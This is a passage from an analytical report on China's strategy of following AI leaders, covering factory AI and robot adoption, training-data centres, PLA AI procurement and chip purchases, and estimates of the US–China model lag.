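About ten in eleven of the rejected cases are fine, so a person still has to check them, but that means checking about 1,100 cases instead of 100,000. To improve accuracy, the company mostly needs more pictures of its own faulty cases, which it can collect without a frontier model.

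At 10 billion operations per picture and 20 pictures a second, the model uses 0.02% of the capacity of one H100. China's older chip factories can make a chip powerful enough to run it.

Chinese industry has mostly started with uses like this. China Policy's *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'* reports that the official list of 151 model cases is heavily concentrated in already highly automated industries, such as electronics, cars and steel. State firms and large companies dominate, and they prefer single tasks such as visual inspection to redesigning a whole process. Linking design, scheduling and maintenance could bring larger gains, but it may also require stronger models and more compute, which would reduce a follower's advantage.

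### Whether AI has made factories more productive

According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *White paper details Shanghai's rise as AI manufacturing hub* (2026), the city's efforts have connected more than 360,000 companies and cut operating costs by 20% and equipment energy use by 10%.

Figures like these can't show how much of the saving came from AI. Companies often buy new machinery at the same time, and the best-run factories tend to adopt AI first. A fairer estimate would compare them with similar factories that didn't adopt it:

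effect of AI = change in adopters' costs − change in similar non-adopters' costs

If costs fell by 20% at factories that adopted AI and by 15% at similar factories that didn't, AI would account for only five percentage points of the drop. Robot counts don't isolate AI's effect either, since a welding arm raises output per worker whether or not AI guides it. The evidence that AI has already made Chinese factories more productive is therefore weak, and many executives in Deloitte's survey were disappointed with their returns.

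### The January 2026 package

The government's plan for changing this is MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued with seven other agencies. It sets targets for 2027:

- 3 to 5 general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, plus specialised models for every industry
- 1,000 industrial AI agents
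- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications in wide use
- 1,000 companies that others can copy

Much of the package suits a country with few advanced chips. The agencies want small models for niche industrial tasks, chips that run models inside devices, and "all-in-one machines", which are servers with a Chinese model preinstalled. They also want companies to appoint chief data officers, and local governments to hand out the compute and model vouchers described in the last section. For humanoids, they call for training grounds and demonstration production lines.

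The method is to show that an application works at a leading company, then spread it to smaller ones. This is a sensible response to Jeffrey Ding's criticism that China is slow to spread technology. But the targets are for numbers of models, datasets and applications, not for defects, costs or output per worker, so officials could meet all of them without making factories more productive.

### Industrial robots

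People often use robot statistics as evidence about AI, but the word "robot" covers very different machines:

- **Conventional industrial robots** are usually mechanical arms that repeat movements an engineer has programmed. Such an arm can weld the same seam thousands of times, but may miss if the part is out of place.
- **AI-guided robots** use sensors and a trained model to choose their movements, so they can pick up parts that lie at random. The newest ones use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.
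- **Humanoids** have roughly human bodies, though some have wheels instead of legs. AI may guide them, but so may a fixed program or a person with a remote control.

The standard figures for industrial robots come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
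|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots, nine times as many as the United States. Electronics companies bought 96,400 of them and carmakers 78,900, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese robot makers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China, down from 57% a year earlier, because sales by foreign suppliers grew faster.

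*Embodied AI*, a 2025 report from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that Beijing wants to make up for weaker compute by deploying AI faster. As evidence, it noted that China had overtaken the United States in factory robots per worker in 2021 and Germany in 2023. But Cheung (2025), in *The PRC’s Robotics Industry*, told a congressional commission that most of China's industrial robots did basic tasks with limited AI. The figures show that Chinese factories are good at adopting automation, which may help them adopt AI later, but they don't show that the factories have done so yet.

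### How many humanoids work in factories

*Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) puts world output of humanoid robots at over 20,000 in 2025, up from under 2,000 in 2024, with Chinese companies making more than 90% of them.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 worldwide, including about 9,700 by AgiBot, over 7,000 by Unitree, over 1,100 by Galbot, about 1,000 by UBTech and 650 by Leju, all Chinese companies. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100, with 8,400 for AgiBot and 5,900 for Unitree, according to GDN Online (2026). A Chinese industry group claimed that China alone had shipped more than 40,000, but 廖 (2026) noted that the group hadn't disclosed its method.

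Even one company's figures depend on what one counts. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215.

The research firms also disagree about what the robots do. The table adds figures from IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*.

| Estimate | Period | Uses counted | Share of humanoids |
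|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, of Interact Analysis | 2025 | Real-world applications | about 10% |
| IDC | 2025 | Everything except performances, education, data collection and guiding visitors | under 15% |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | Manufacturing, warehouses and logistics | 18% |
| Smart Analytics Global, in TechRepublic | First half of 2026 | Industrial and commercial uses | over 70% |

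The last figure probably uses a much broader definition. A robot hired to dance in a shopping centre is in commercial use, for example, and Counterpoint says AgiBot's X2 robots are popular with companies that rent out robots for shows. It says shows, research and data collection together account for over 60% of shipments.

Counterpoint puts manufacturing's share of humanoid robots at 13% when counted alone, or about 2,900 robots in six months. China installs about 60 times as many industrial robots in the same time. Many of the 2,900 are probably being tested, since Wang found that most real-world projects in 2025 were small tests that depended on subsidies, strategic investors or business partners. Far fewer humanoids are likely to be doing factory work that covers its cost.

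Since then, robots serving the public in parks, shops and other venues have accounted for most of the growth, and Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) ("Global humanoid shipments pass 16,000 in the third quarter").

### Dexterity, reliability and cost

Robot hands are still less dexterous than human hands, Chen says, and a model trained on text is bad at judging distances or anticipating how objects will move. Industry executives quoted in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) said the machines struggle when a task differs from the routine they were programmed for.

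Small error rates are expensive in a factory. A robot that moves 600 parts an hour and succeeds 99% of the time fails six times an hour. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, that worker can look after only five robots. At 99.9%, the same worker could look after 50.

Price matters as much. UBTech earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, or roughly 760,000 yuan each, including services. If a factory worker costs 100,000 yuan a year and a robot works two shifts at half a person's speed, the robot replaces one worker and takes almost eight years to pay for itself, before repairs and electricity. If the price fell to 200,000 yuan and the robot reached 80% of a person's speed, it would replace 1.6 workers and pay for itself in 15 months.

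Chinese companies are good at cutting prices, as they showed with solar panels and electric cars. Improvements in speed and reliability are less certain, because they depend mostly on better models and training data.

### Centres for recording training data

Language models can learn from the web, but robots need data on physical movement, such as how much force a hand uses to open a drawer, and the web contains very little of it. Chinese governments and companies have therefore set up centres where people show robots what to do. In some, a trainer moves a robot by remote control. In others, people in motion-capture suits fold laundry while sensors record their movements, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026).

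For a robot under remote control, the computer saves what the cameras saw, the positions of the joints and the movement the trainer chose, many times a second. After staff remove bad recordings and label the rest, engineers train a model to choose the same movements. A simple version reduces the loss

L = (1/T) × Σ (aₜ − âₜ)²

where aₜ is the trainer's movement at step t, âₜ is the model's and T is the number of steps. This resembles distillation, with a person as the teacher. One difficulty is that a small error can leave the robot's hand in a position that no trainer ever recorded, where the next error is likely to be larger. The recordings therefore need to include recoveries from mistakes as well as perfect attempts.

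China had opened more than 70 embodied AI training centres by the end of June 2026, and over 40 more were under construction or planned. Zhejiang province has the most, with 14, according to Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says* (2026). The founder of a robot company in Hangzhou told Xinhua that the training data for a single application used to cost tens of millions of yuan, and that the local centre now provides everything in one place.

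A centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and produces over 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). That is 500 per trainer, or about one a minute. If each piece lasted a minute, the centre would record over 80,000 hours in a working year, but in April IDC put the total for all of China at "tens of thousands of hours". The pieces are probably much shorter, or most centres produce far less.

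It isn't clear how much of this data will be useful. A recording made with one robot's arms may not be useful for a robot with different arms, and a centre's mock kitchen can't reproduce every real kitchen. Conventional factory robots add little useful data despite their huge numbers, because an arm that repeats one movement all day produces almost the same recording each time.

The centres also buy robots, which makes demand harder to judge. UBTech and Leju supply them. If each of the roughly 110 centres that are open, planned or under construction held 100 robots, they would need 11,000, about half of what Counterpoint says the industry shipped in six months. Those sales will largely stop once the centres have enough robots, unless the data makes the robots useful to other buyers.

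### Foreign parts and chips

Chinese robot makers have relied on foreign companies for some of the parts that need the most precision. Cheung described several in early 2025:

- Harmonic reducers are compact gears that let a joint move slowly and precisely. One Japanese company had 80% of the international market, while the Chinese firm Green Harmonic had about 26% of the market in China.
- Planetary roller screws turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, for example in a leg. Japanese and European companies had about 90% of the Chinese market in 2022.
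- Six-axis force sensors measure how hard a hand is pushing and twisting. An American company, ATI, leads the market, and force sensors can make up 15% of the cost of a robot's components.

China is much stronger at making the magnets that motors need. It produced over 230,000 tons of the main type in 2022, though less than 30% of that met high-performance standards.

Some of these figures are four years old. In August 2026 the head of the Chinese industry group said that Chinese companies could make everything from key chips to complete robots. Both accounts could be right, since making a part is easier than making one as precise and durable as the best foreign version. Output grew tenfold in 2025, so a lack of parts hasn't stopped Chinese companies from building humanoids in large numbers. Weaker parts would matter more in a factory than on a stage, because a factory robot has to repeat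 precise movements for years.

Cheung also listed high-performance AI chips among the foreign parts. A robot usually needs a chip on board because waiting for an answer from a distant data centre could make it drop something. A robot whose model has 3 billion parameters and processes 500 tokens of images and instructions ten times a second would need 30 trillion operations a second, assuming the usual two operations per parameter per token. That is about 3% of an H100's capacity. At 40% efficiency, 100,000 such robots would need about 7,500 H100-equivalents. China's chip shortage is therefore unlikely to stop it from running robots, though training their models still takes large data-centre chips.

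### American software and the fear of a bubble

American companies lead in the software. Chan said that Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind make the best robot models, and that Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving. But Chan thought American robot companies might struggle to match China's scale of production.

China makes far more cars than the United States, yet American companies were still ahead in self-driving software in April 2026. Since a self-driving car is a robot, this suggests that China's manufacturing may not give it the lead in other robots. But a good robot model is of little use without robots to run it. If an American company solves dexterity first and Chinese companies can reproduce the result within months, China could gain more from the breakthrough than the inventor does, because it has cheaper robots and more factories.

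Chinese officials worry about building too much too early. MIIT counted more than 140 makers of humanoid robots and over 330 robot models in 2025, and the government warned that year of a possible bubble (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026 the state planning agency again warned against "blind imitation" and a herd-like rush into robotics, according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026).

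Other officials have encouraged the rush. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reports that a national programme launched in June 2026 requires local governments and state-owned companies to test and deploy humanoids this year. Orders in 2025 totalled more than 2 billion yuan, many of them already from state-owned companies, according to the bank Morgan Stanley. These purchases give engineers experience with real sites, but make it hard to tell whether customers would buy the robots with their own money.

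Outside analysts share the concern. Li (2026) wrote in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many. Kynge (2026) predicted in *Is China's humanoid robot industry a bubble?* that doubts about demand would last until humanoids have their "ChatGPT moment".

Unitree's accounts are the best evidence against a bubble in humanoid robots. In the first nine months of 2026, the company made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its main humanoid sells best in research and education, so there is a market outside factories. But that market is probably too small to support 140 companies, and sales to it won't make Chinese manufacturing more productive.

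Wang doesn't expect humanoids to become commercially viable on a large scale until after 2032, while Chen thinks the technical problems might take five to ten years to solve. Most of today's robots will be obsolete by then, but the suppliers, engineers and recorded data will still be useful. If the problems are solved, Chen expects the same falling prices, excess factories and surge of exports that China saw with solar panels and electric cars.

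## Military use

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), seek AI in the same market as the country's factories and offices. Public records list thousands of requests and contracts but contain very little evidence of whether the products work. A lag of a few months in AI probably matters little for cheap drones, but it matters more for hacking.

### What intelligentized warfare means

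Chinese leaders describe the PLA's development in three overlapping stages. Mechanization gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatization connected them through data networks. Intelligentization adds AI that analyses the data, advises commanders and steers uncrewed machines. The PLA intends to become a fully intelligentized force by 2035, according to T2COM (2025), a US Army command. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an essay in the PLA's newspaper called intelligentized air combat inevitable.

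Chinese doctrine treats an enemy's forces as a connected system. The PLA would strike the command posts, sensors and communication links that the other forces depend on, rather than try to destroy every ship and aircraft. This requires finding targets quickly. A satellite might photograph a stretch of sea, and an image model might mark the ships in it. Other software would compare them with radio signals and public shipping data to pick out the warships. A decision-support system, which ranks options for a commander, would then suggest a weapon.

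Speed matters because the target moves. If a ship travels at speed v and the last sighting was t hours ago, it could be anywhere within

area = π × (v × t)²

A target moving at 55 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 9,500 square kilometres an hour after it was last located, but only 260 after ten minutes. Much of this time saving can come from better data links and small image models, without a frontier model.

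### From a public notice to a working system

For an unclassified project, a PLA unit publishes a notice describing what it wants, companies bid, and the unit announces the winner. If the job involves an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, the winner can install it on a server inside the military network and connect it to the unit's documents or sensors without the developer's permission or knowledge. The winner may also train the model further on military examples. The unit then tries out the system, perhaps in an exercise, and decides whether to buy more.

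Outsiders can usually follow this process only as far as the contract. Chinese state media sometimes show trials but may exaggerate how well they went. Outsiders can be fairly sure a system is in service only when they see the PLA using it.

### What the PLA asked for

The main evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many concerned finding and tracking targets. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, work out the orbits of satellites and detect camouflaged targets. Several requests seem aimed at American strengths, particularly submarines and space systems.

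Other requests were for systems to predict social unrest from news and social media, or to translate Ukrainian documents. One unit wanted a library of faked video, audio and text in at least ten languages, with tools for replacing people's faces in videos.

Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues took this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting widely and may not expect much of any single project. They found no requests for major weapons. Many notices also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the newest companies.

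CSET's figure of 9,000 covers anything that might support AI or autonomous systems, including data storage and virtual-reality equipment. It does not include classified projects. CSET used an OpenAI model to help sort the documents. The notices are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual ones because they are sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check its reading of them.

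### Who won the contracts

An earlier study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The number published between May and December rose by 20% from the first year to the second. The 2,090 contracts with a stated price were worth $535.5 million in total, an average of about $256,000. If China spends $300 billion a year on its armed forces, this total is less than 0.1% of its military spending over the two years.

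Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did.

Sun (2026) concluded in *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* that private firms are doing "most of the delivering". Contract values suggest otherwise, although a contract doesn't show that the work was delivered. Among the 338 contract winners, state-owned companies won contracts worth $242.9 million, against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors, and their average contract was over four times as large. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the electronics group CETC, both state bodies, won the most contracts, with 92 and 90 respectively.

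Civilian universities also take part. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts for work that included tracking fast-moving targets and quickly generating designs for underwater drones, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

### Commercial models, swarms and robots

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By March, a military unit in Anhui province had asked for DeepSeek to be built into a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes this request and several later ones. McFaul and Bresnick have also seen requests for DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs.

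The PLA's interest in robots goes beyond buying commercial ones. Its four-legged "wolves" build on advances in civilian robotics and appear in training footage, according to a memo from an American think tank (FDD, 2026). CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* describes research by PLA-linked scientists on drone swarms that could kill in cities with little human oversight. CSET researchers also wrote in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article, that the PLA is developing swarms that can coordinate attacks.

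The table shows how far public evidence goes for each system.

| System | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis | Request, August 2025 | McFaul and Bresnick |
| DeepSeek-based command system for a group of uncrewed vehicles | Request | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Control of more than 80 aircraft at once over 200 miles | Request, 2023–24 | Probasco and colleagues |
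| DeepSeek-based assessment of battlefield scenarios | University demonstration | Sun |
| Aerial swarms that find, track and attack targets | Prototype or earlier | *China’s AI Arsenal* |
| Robot wolves that scout, breach obstacles and carry supplies | Tests and training | FDD |
| TB-001 combat drone | In service, with reconnaissance flights near Japan and Taiwan | McFaul and colleagues |

The TB-001, the only fielded system in the table, is one of the first complete weapons the PLA is known to have bought from a company not owned by the state. Its flights show that the drone works, but not how much it relies on AI.

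The university demonstration is less impressive than it sounds. Researchers in Xi'an reported that their system assessed 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, and estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, too little for careful planning. A fast answer is also of little use if it's wrong, and the comparison doesn't measure accuracy.

### Nvidia chips at blacklisted universities

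In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles, bought two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, found the purchase in a review of 26 Chinese records for Reuters. The university has been on the American Entity List since 2001 and won 33 of the contracts in CSET's data. Beihang University, which also works closely with the defence industry, bought four older A800 chips in April. CNN then counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

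Bloomberg's earlier review, *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs*, found universities seeking H200s but did not establish whether any had got them. The new records list a supplier and a price, but they don't show where the supplier got the chips. The H200s cost about $61,000 each, roughly twice the usual price, which would fit smuggled goods. They could also be licensed chips that another Chinese customer resold. The buyer was the university's management school, so the military purpose of the purchase is unclear.

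Renting was cheaper. The university's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for about 441,000 yuan, to use servers that each had eight H200s for training AI models. If each contract covered one server, the school paid about $1.50 per chip-hour, less than the $2 DeepSeek assumed for its own chips.

Eight H200s running at 40% efficiency would need almost a century to repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But in seven months they could train an existing 70-billion-parameter model on over 100 billion tokens of extra text, which is plenty for adapting it to a military task. The eight chips also have enough memory to hold V4 Pro.

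Some PLA purchases are much larger. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which named specific chips. The largest contract was for a $55 million cluster of 474 machines at the National University of Defense Technology. Even if spent entirely on H100s at $30,000 each, that money would have bought only about 1,800. The PLA's logistics force also signed a deal to rent up to 20 million yuan of chip time. One supplier charged another institution 10 yuan an hour for H800s. At that price, the deal would cover up to 2 million chip-hours, about 70% of the official figure for training DeepSeek's V3.

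Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 of the records, more than any other chip. The United States didn't ban its sale to China until October 2022, so some of these purchases may have been legal. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, found that US export controls had caused failed tenders and supply shortages but had not cut off access.

McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American AI hardware, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signals with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. An Nvidia spokesperson has responded to such reports by saying that advanced AI systems typically use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. A military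 unit can run a frontier model on a single server, though the spokesperson has a fair point about training one.

Export controls are unlikely to stop the PLA from getting a few dozen chips, but they can slow the commercial laboratories that need tens of thousands, and the PLA uses those laboratories' models. McFaul and Bresnick make this argument for tighter controls, and it seems stronger than the one based on the universities' purchases. The Pentagon's experience also suggests that compute matters to armed forces. Its existing computers were unsuited to Project Maven, an early effort to analyse drone video with AI, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*.

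### Where a few months matter

A small drone can't carry the hardware for a frontier model. It can carry a chip that runs a small image model, which is useful when the enemy jams its radio link. For such weapons, the number of drones can make up for weaker software. If each drone has a probability p of hitting a target, and the drones succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n drones hits is

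P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have at least a 90% chance of a hit, an attacker needs four drones if each has a 50% chance of hitting, and seven if each has a 30% chance. China can probably spare the extra three. T2COM expects the PLA to absorb heavy drone losses in a war because it has so many drones.

Drones that run the same model don't fail independently. A decoy that fools one may fool them all, in which case sending more won't help. The PLA would then need a better model, or at least better training data. That data would have to come from sensors like the PLA's own, and a stronger chatbot wouldn't supply it.

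Having the strongest model matters more directly in hacking. Kimi K3 failed in all 41 of its attempts to take over a browser, while the best American models succeeded in about half of theirs. Running a thousand copies of a model that almost never succeeds gains little. A lead also gives defenders time to use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before a rival's model can exploit them. But many organisations are slow to install repairs, and Chinese hackers were getting into American telephone networks before models had these skills. If its models lagged by several months, the PLA would lose some opportunities but could still get into American networks.

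A stronger model might find weaknesses in a military plan that a weaker one would miss, but this is hard to test outside a war. Last year's models could already do many of the tasks in the requests, such as translating and summarising reports. The PLA laboratory that wanted DeepSeek-70B chose a model about a tenth the size of R1, although R1 was already available.

What matters to a soldier is the age of the model actually in use. China's lag in military hands is therefore

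military lag = lag between laboratories + China's adoption time − America's adoption time

If Chinese models are four months behind, and the PLA takes eight months to put a new one into service while the American military takes twelve, the two sides will be using equally good models. Nobody outside the two militaries knows the real adoption times. The Anhui unit asked for DeepSeek about two months after R1's release. With a typical deadline, it could have had a system within five to eight months, plus the time needed to choose a supplier, but whether it did isn't public.

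### Experience, data and trust

The PLA has little combat experience, having last fought a major war in 1979. This makes it harder to train military AI, which needs data that the internet doesn't provide, such as secret images of weapons and the signals of enemy radars. It also makes the results harder to judge. *China's AI Arsenal* points out that in Ukraine, building a drone has proved much easier than training operators, coordinating attacks and avoiding friendly drones.

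China's leaders want decision-support systems partly to make up for commanders whose judgement they don't trust. But an inexperienced officer may be the least able to notice when the system is wrong. Several of the requested systems would also draw on public news and social media, which an enemy could fill with false reports. In a crisis, that could lead the PLA to misread American intentions.

Another obstacle is centralised command, which Cheung thinks may slow the PLA's move to fully autonomous weapons. Drones that lose contact with headquarters are most useful if they can act alone, but leaders who distrust their officers may not want to give machines more freedom than they give those officers.

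Corruption makes the contract figures less reliable. Sun gives the example of 100 Trust, a 266-person company that won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from bidding for a year for submitting false documents. The ban suggests that the PLA struggles to check suppliers' claims before signing contracts, though it doesn't prove that the company's products failed.

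China has removed more than 100 senior officers, many in cases tied to corrupt procurement. Sun thinks the purge may help small private companies, because personal connections now count for less. But removing experienced buyers could also leave the PLA worse at telling good AI from bad. The purge could delay the move from trials to wide use of AI, even if the number of new requests keeps rising.

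### The American military

The American military has many of the same aims. It uses the Maven Smart System to help find targets, and plans to buy thousands of cheap, expendable drones through its Replicator programme. *China’s AI Arsenal* credits the United States with more computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but calls its purchasing "glacial". Congress and the Trump administration have begun to change the rules, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered officials to remove obstacles to using AI.

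The two militaries also get their models differently. American forces need the cooperation of companies that keep their best weights secret. By March 2026, negotiations with Anthropic had failed and the government had declared the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred it from government work. The PLA can use open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, because a developer can't take back weights it has already published. It would need that cooperation for closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, though Beijing has more ways than Washington to make a company cooperate.

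## Whether staying a few months behind is good enough

A country that stays a few months behind loses little if AI keeps improving at its present pace and its benefits come slowly, through wide use. It could lose a great deal if AI speeds up AI research, because a lag of a few months would then mean a much larger gap in AI capability. The dispute over fast following is largely about which of these is happening.

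### Why following can pay

A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failures. If a laboratory tries ten training methods at full scale and one works, a rival that learns which one worked can pay for one run instead of ten.

Waiting also reduces the compute needed for the same result. If better methods cut that compute sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²⁵ six months later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models hardware growth instead. In its scenario, a laboratory's compute quadruples in a year, so one that starts a year late can repeat the leader's research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest to serve customers. But this assumes that the late starter's chip supply grows as fast as the leader's, which Chinese laboratories can't count on.

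Many uses of AI, such as factory inspection and military translation, don't require the newest model. Jeffrey Ding concludes from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that countries gain most by spreading them widely, which takes decades. In ChinAI, he wrote that electricity changed armed forces mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than through new weapons. If AI spreads that slowly, a lag of six months will hardly matter. This supports following as a strategy, but not necessarily for China, which Ding considers slow to adopt new technology.

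A follower also risks less money. American spending on AI computing infrastructure could pass $2.8 trillion by 2029, and Chan warned in a commentary for Brookings that the United States could end up making "a giant, risky bet on AGI". If the most expensive models earn too little, Chinese companies will have lost much less than American ones.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leads in AI disappear too fast to bring a lasting advantage. One of its main examples is weak because it relies on the misleading $6 million figure for DeepSeek. The short lags analysts have measured since then are better evidence for this claim.

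### What a lag means in numbers

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose a leading laboratory's compute grows at that rate and its methods improve sixfold a year. Its effective compute then grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year. If a follower is L months behind, the leader has this many times as much effective compute:

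gap = 15^(L/12)

The last column of the table shows what would happen if AI doubled the pace of progress, so that the same 15-fold growth took six months.

| Lag | Gap at today's pace | Gap at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 2 times | about 4 times |
| 6 months | about 4 times | 15 times |
| 12 months | 15 times | 225 times |

These figures are only an illustration. A laboratory's compute may grow faster than chip sales, and 15 times as much effective compute doesn't make a model 15 times as good. The length of the tasks that leading models can finish has been doubling every five to seven months, so a fourfold gap in effective compute corresponds to roughly a twofold gap in task length.

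The gap in ability can grow even if the lag stays constant and progress doesn't speed up. Suppose the length of the tasks AI models can finish doubles every six months, and the follower is six months behind. When the leader's model can finish 16-hour tasks, the follower's can finish 8-hour ones. A year later the figures are 64 and 32 hours. The lag is still six months, but the difference has grown from 8 hours to 32. This difference doesn't matter to a company whose tasks all take less than a day. But if a valuable project takes 50 hours, only the leader's model can do it until the follower's next doubling.

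If progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger gap. A six-month lag would go from a fourfold gap to a 15-fold one, and an analyst who measured only the number of months would miss the change.

### Why following can fail

A lead in compute may build on itself, because developers need compute to find better methods and models now help develop their successors. Anthropic writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger version of this view, in which the first developer to automate AI research can turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one.

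Faster research doesn't lengthen a lag by itself, though. If two laboratories have equal chips, and each one's research speed depends only on how good its own models are, a follower six months behind will go through the same acceleration and stay six months behind. But the gap in ability could become enormous in the meantime, and the leader might use it to stop the follower.

The lag grows if the follower is also slower. A laboratory that starts six months behind and takes a year to repeat six months of the leader's progress will be a year behind after one year. China's chip shortage therefore matters more to this argument than who automates research first.

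Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves. If followers can't query a model, they can't distil it or use it to write code, while the leader can still do both.

Chinese developers also depend on American chips, models and published research, which Americans can try to cut off. According to IFP, the Washington think tank that estimated China's use of rented chips, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300 chips rented through a cloud service in Thailand. Renting chips this way would now probably require a licence. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever the companies are based, as Chhabra (2025) told senators on its behalf. The fake accounts show that people can get around such a ban. American companies can also publish less research, but they can't hide what their models can do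 once they sell them.

IFP estimates that America's current tenfold advantage in compute gives it a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls could increase that advantage to more than a hundredfold, which IFP thinks would add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add another seven months, according to an American industry estimate. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years.

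The estimated effect of compute is plausible. With 15-fold annual growth, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 10 months and a hundredfold advantage about 20. The seven-month estimate for distillation is harder to trust because it comes from an industry that wants protection from copying.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In Anthropic's first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and disrupts distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Anthropic argues that acting now could "lock in" such a lead and give democracies time to set rules for AI and find flaws in their own computer systems.

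In the second scenario, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. They are slightly weaker, but China puts them to work faster in its economy and armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap computing services abroad. The balance of power shifts towards China.

In the bad outcome Anthropic describes, China's fast-follow strategy succeeds. Anthropic considers the ability of models more important than their adoption, but it concedes that faster adoption can outweigh weaker models. Even a long American lead in models might therefore not be enough, so Anthropic also asks for faster adoption in democracies.

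In the illustration above, a lead of 12 to 24 months means having 15 to 225 times as much effective compute. IFP's estimates suggest that reaching the upper end would require very tight chip controls and an end to most distillation. Washington has since restricted chip rentals, but "lock in" still seems too confident a phrase for a lead that depends on catching smugglers and fake accounts year after year.

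Anthropic would gain commercially from this policy, and it timed its paper deliberately. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out that Anthropic published the paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the industry and preparing to go public, and questioned whether AI companies should regulate themselves.

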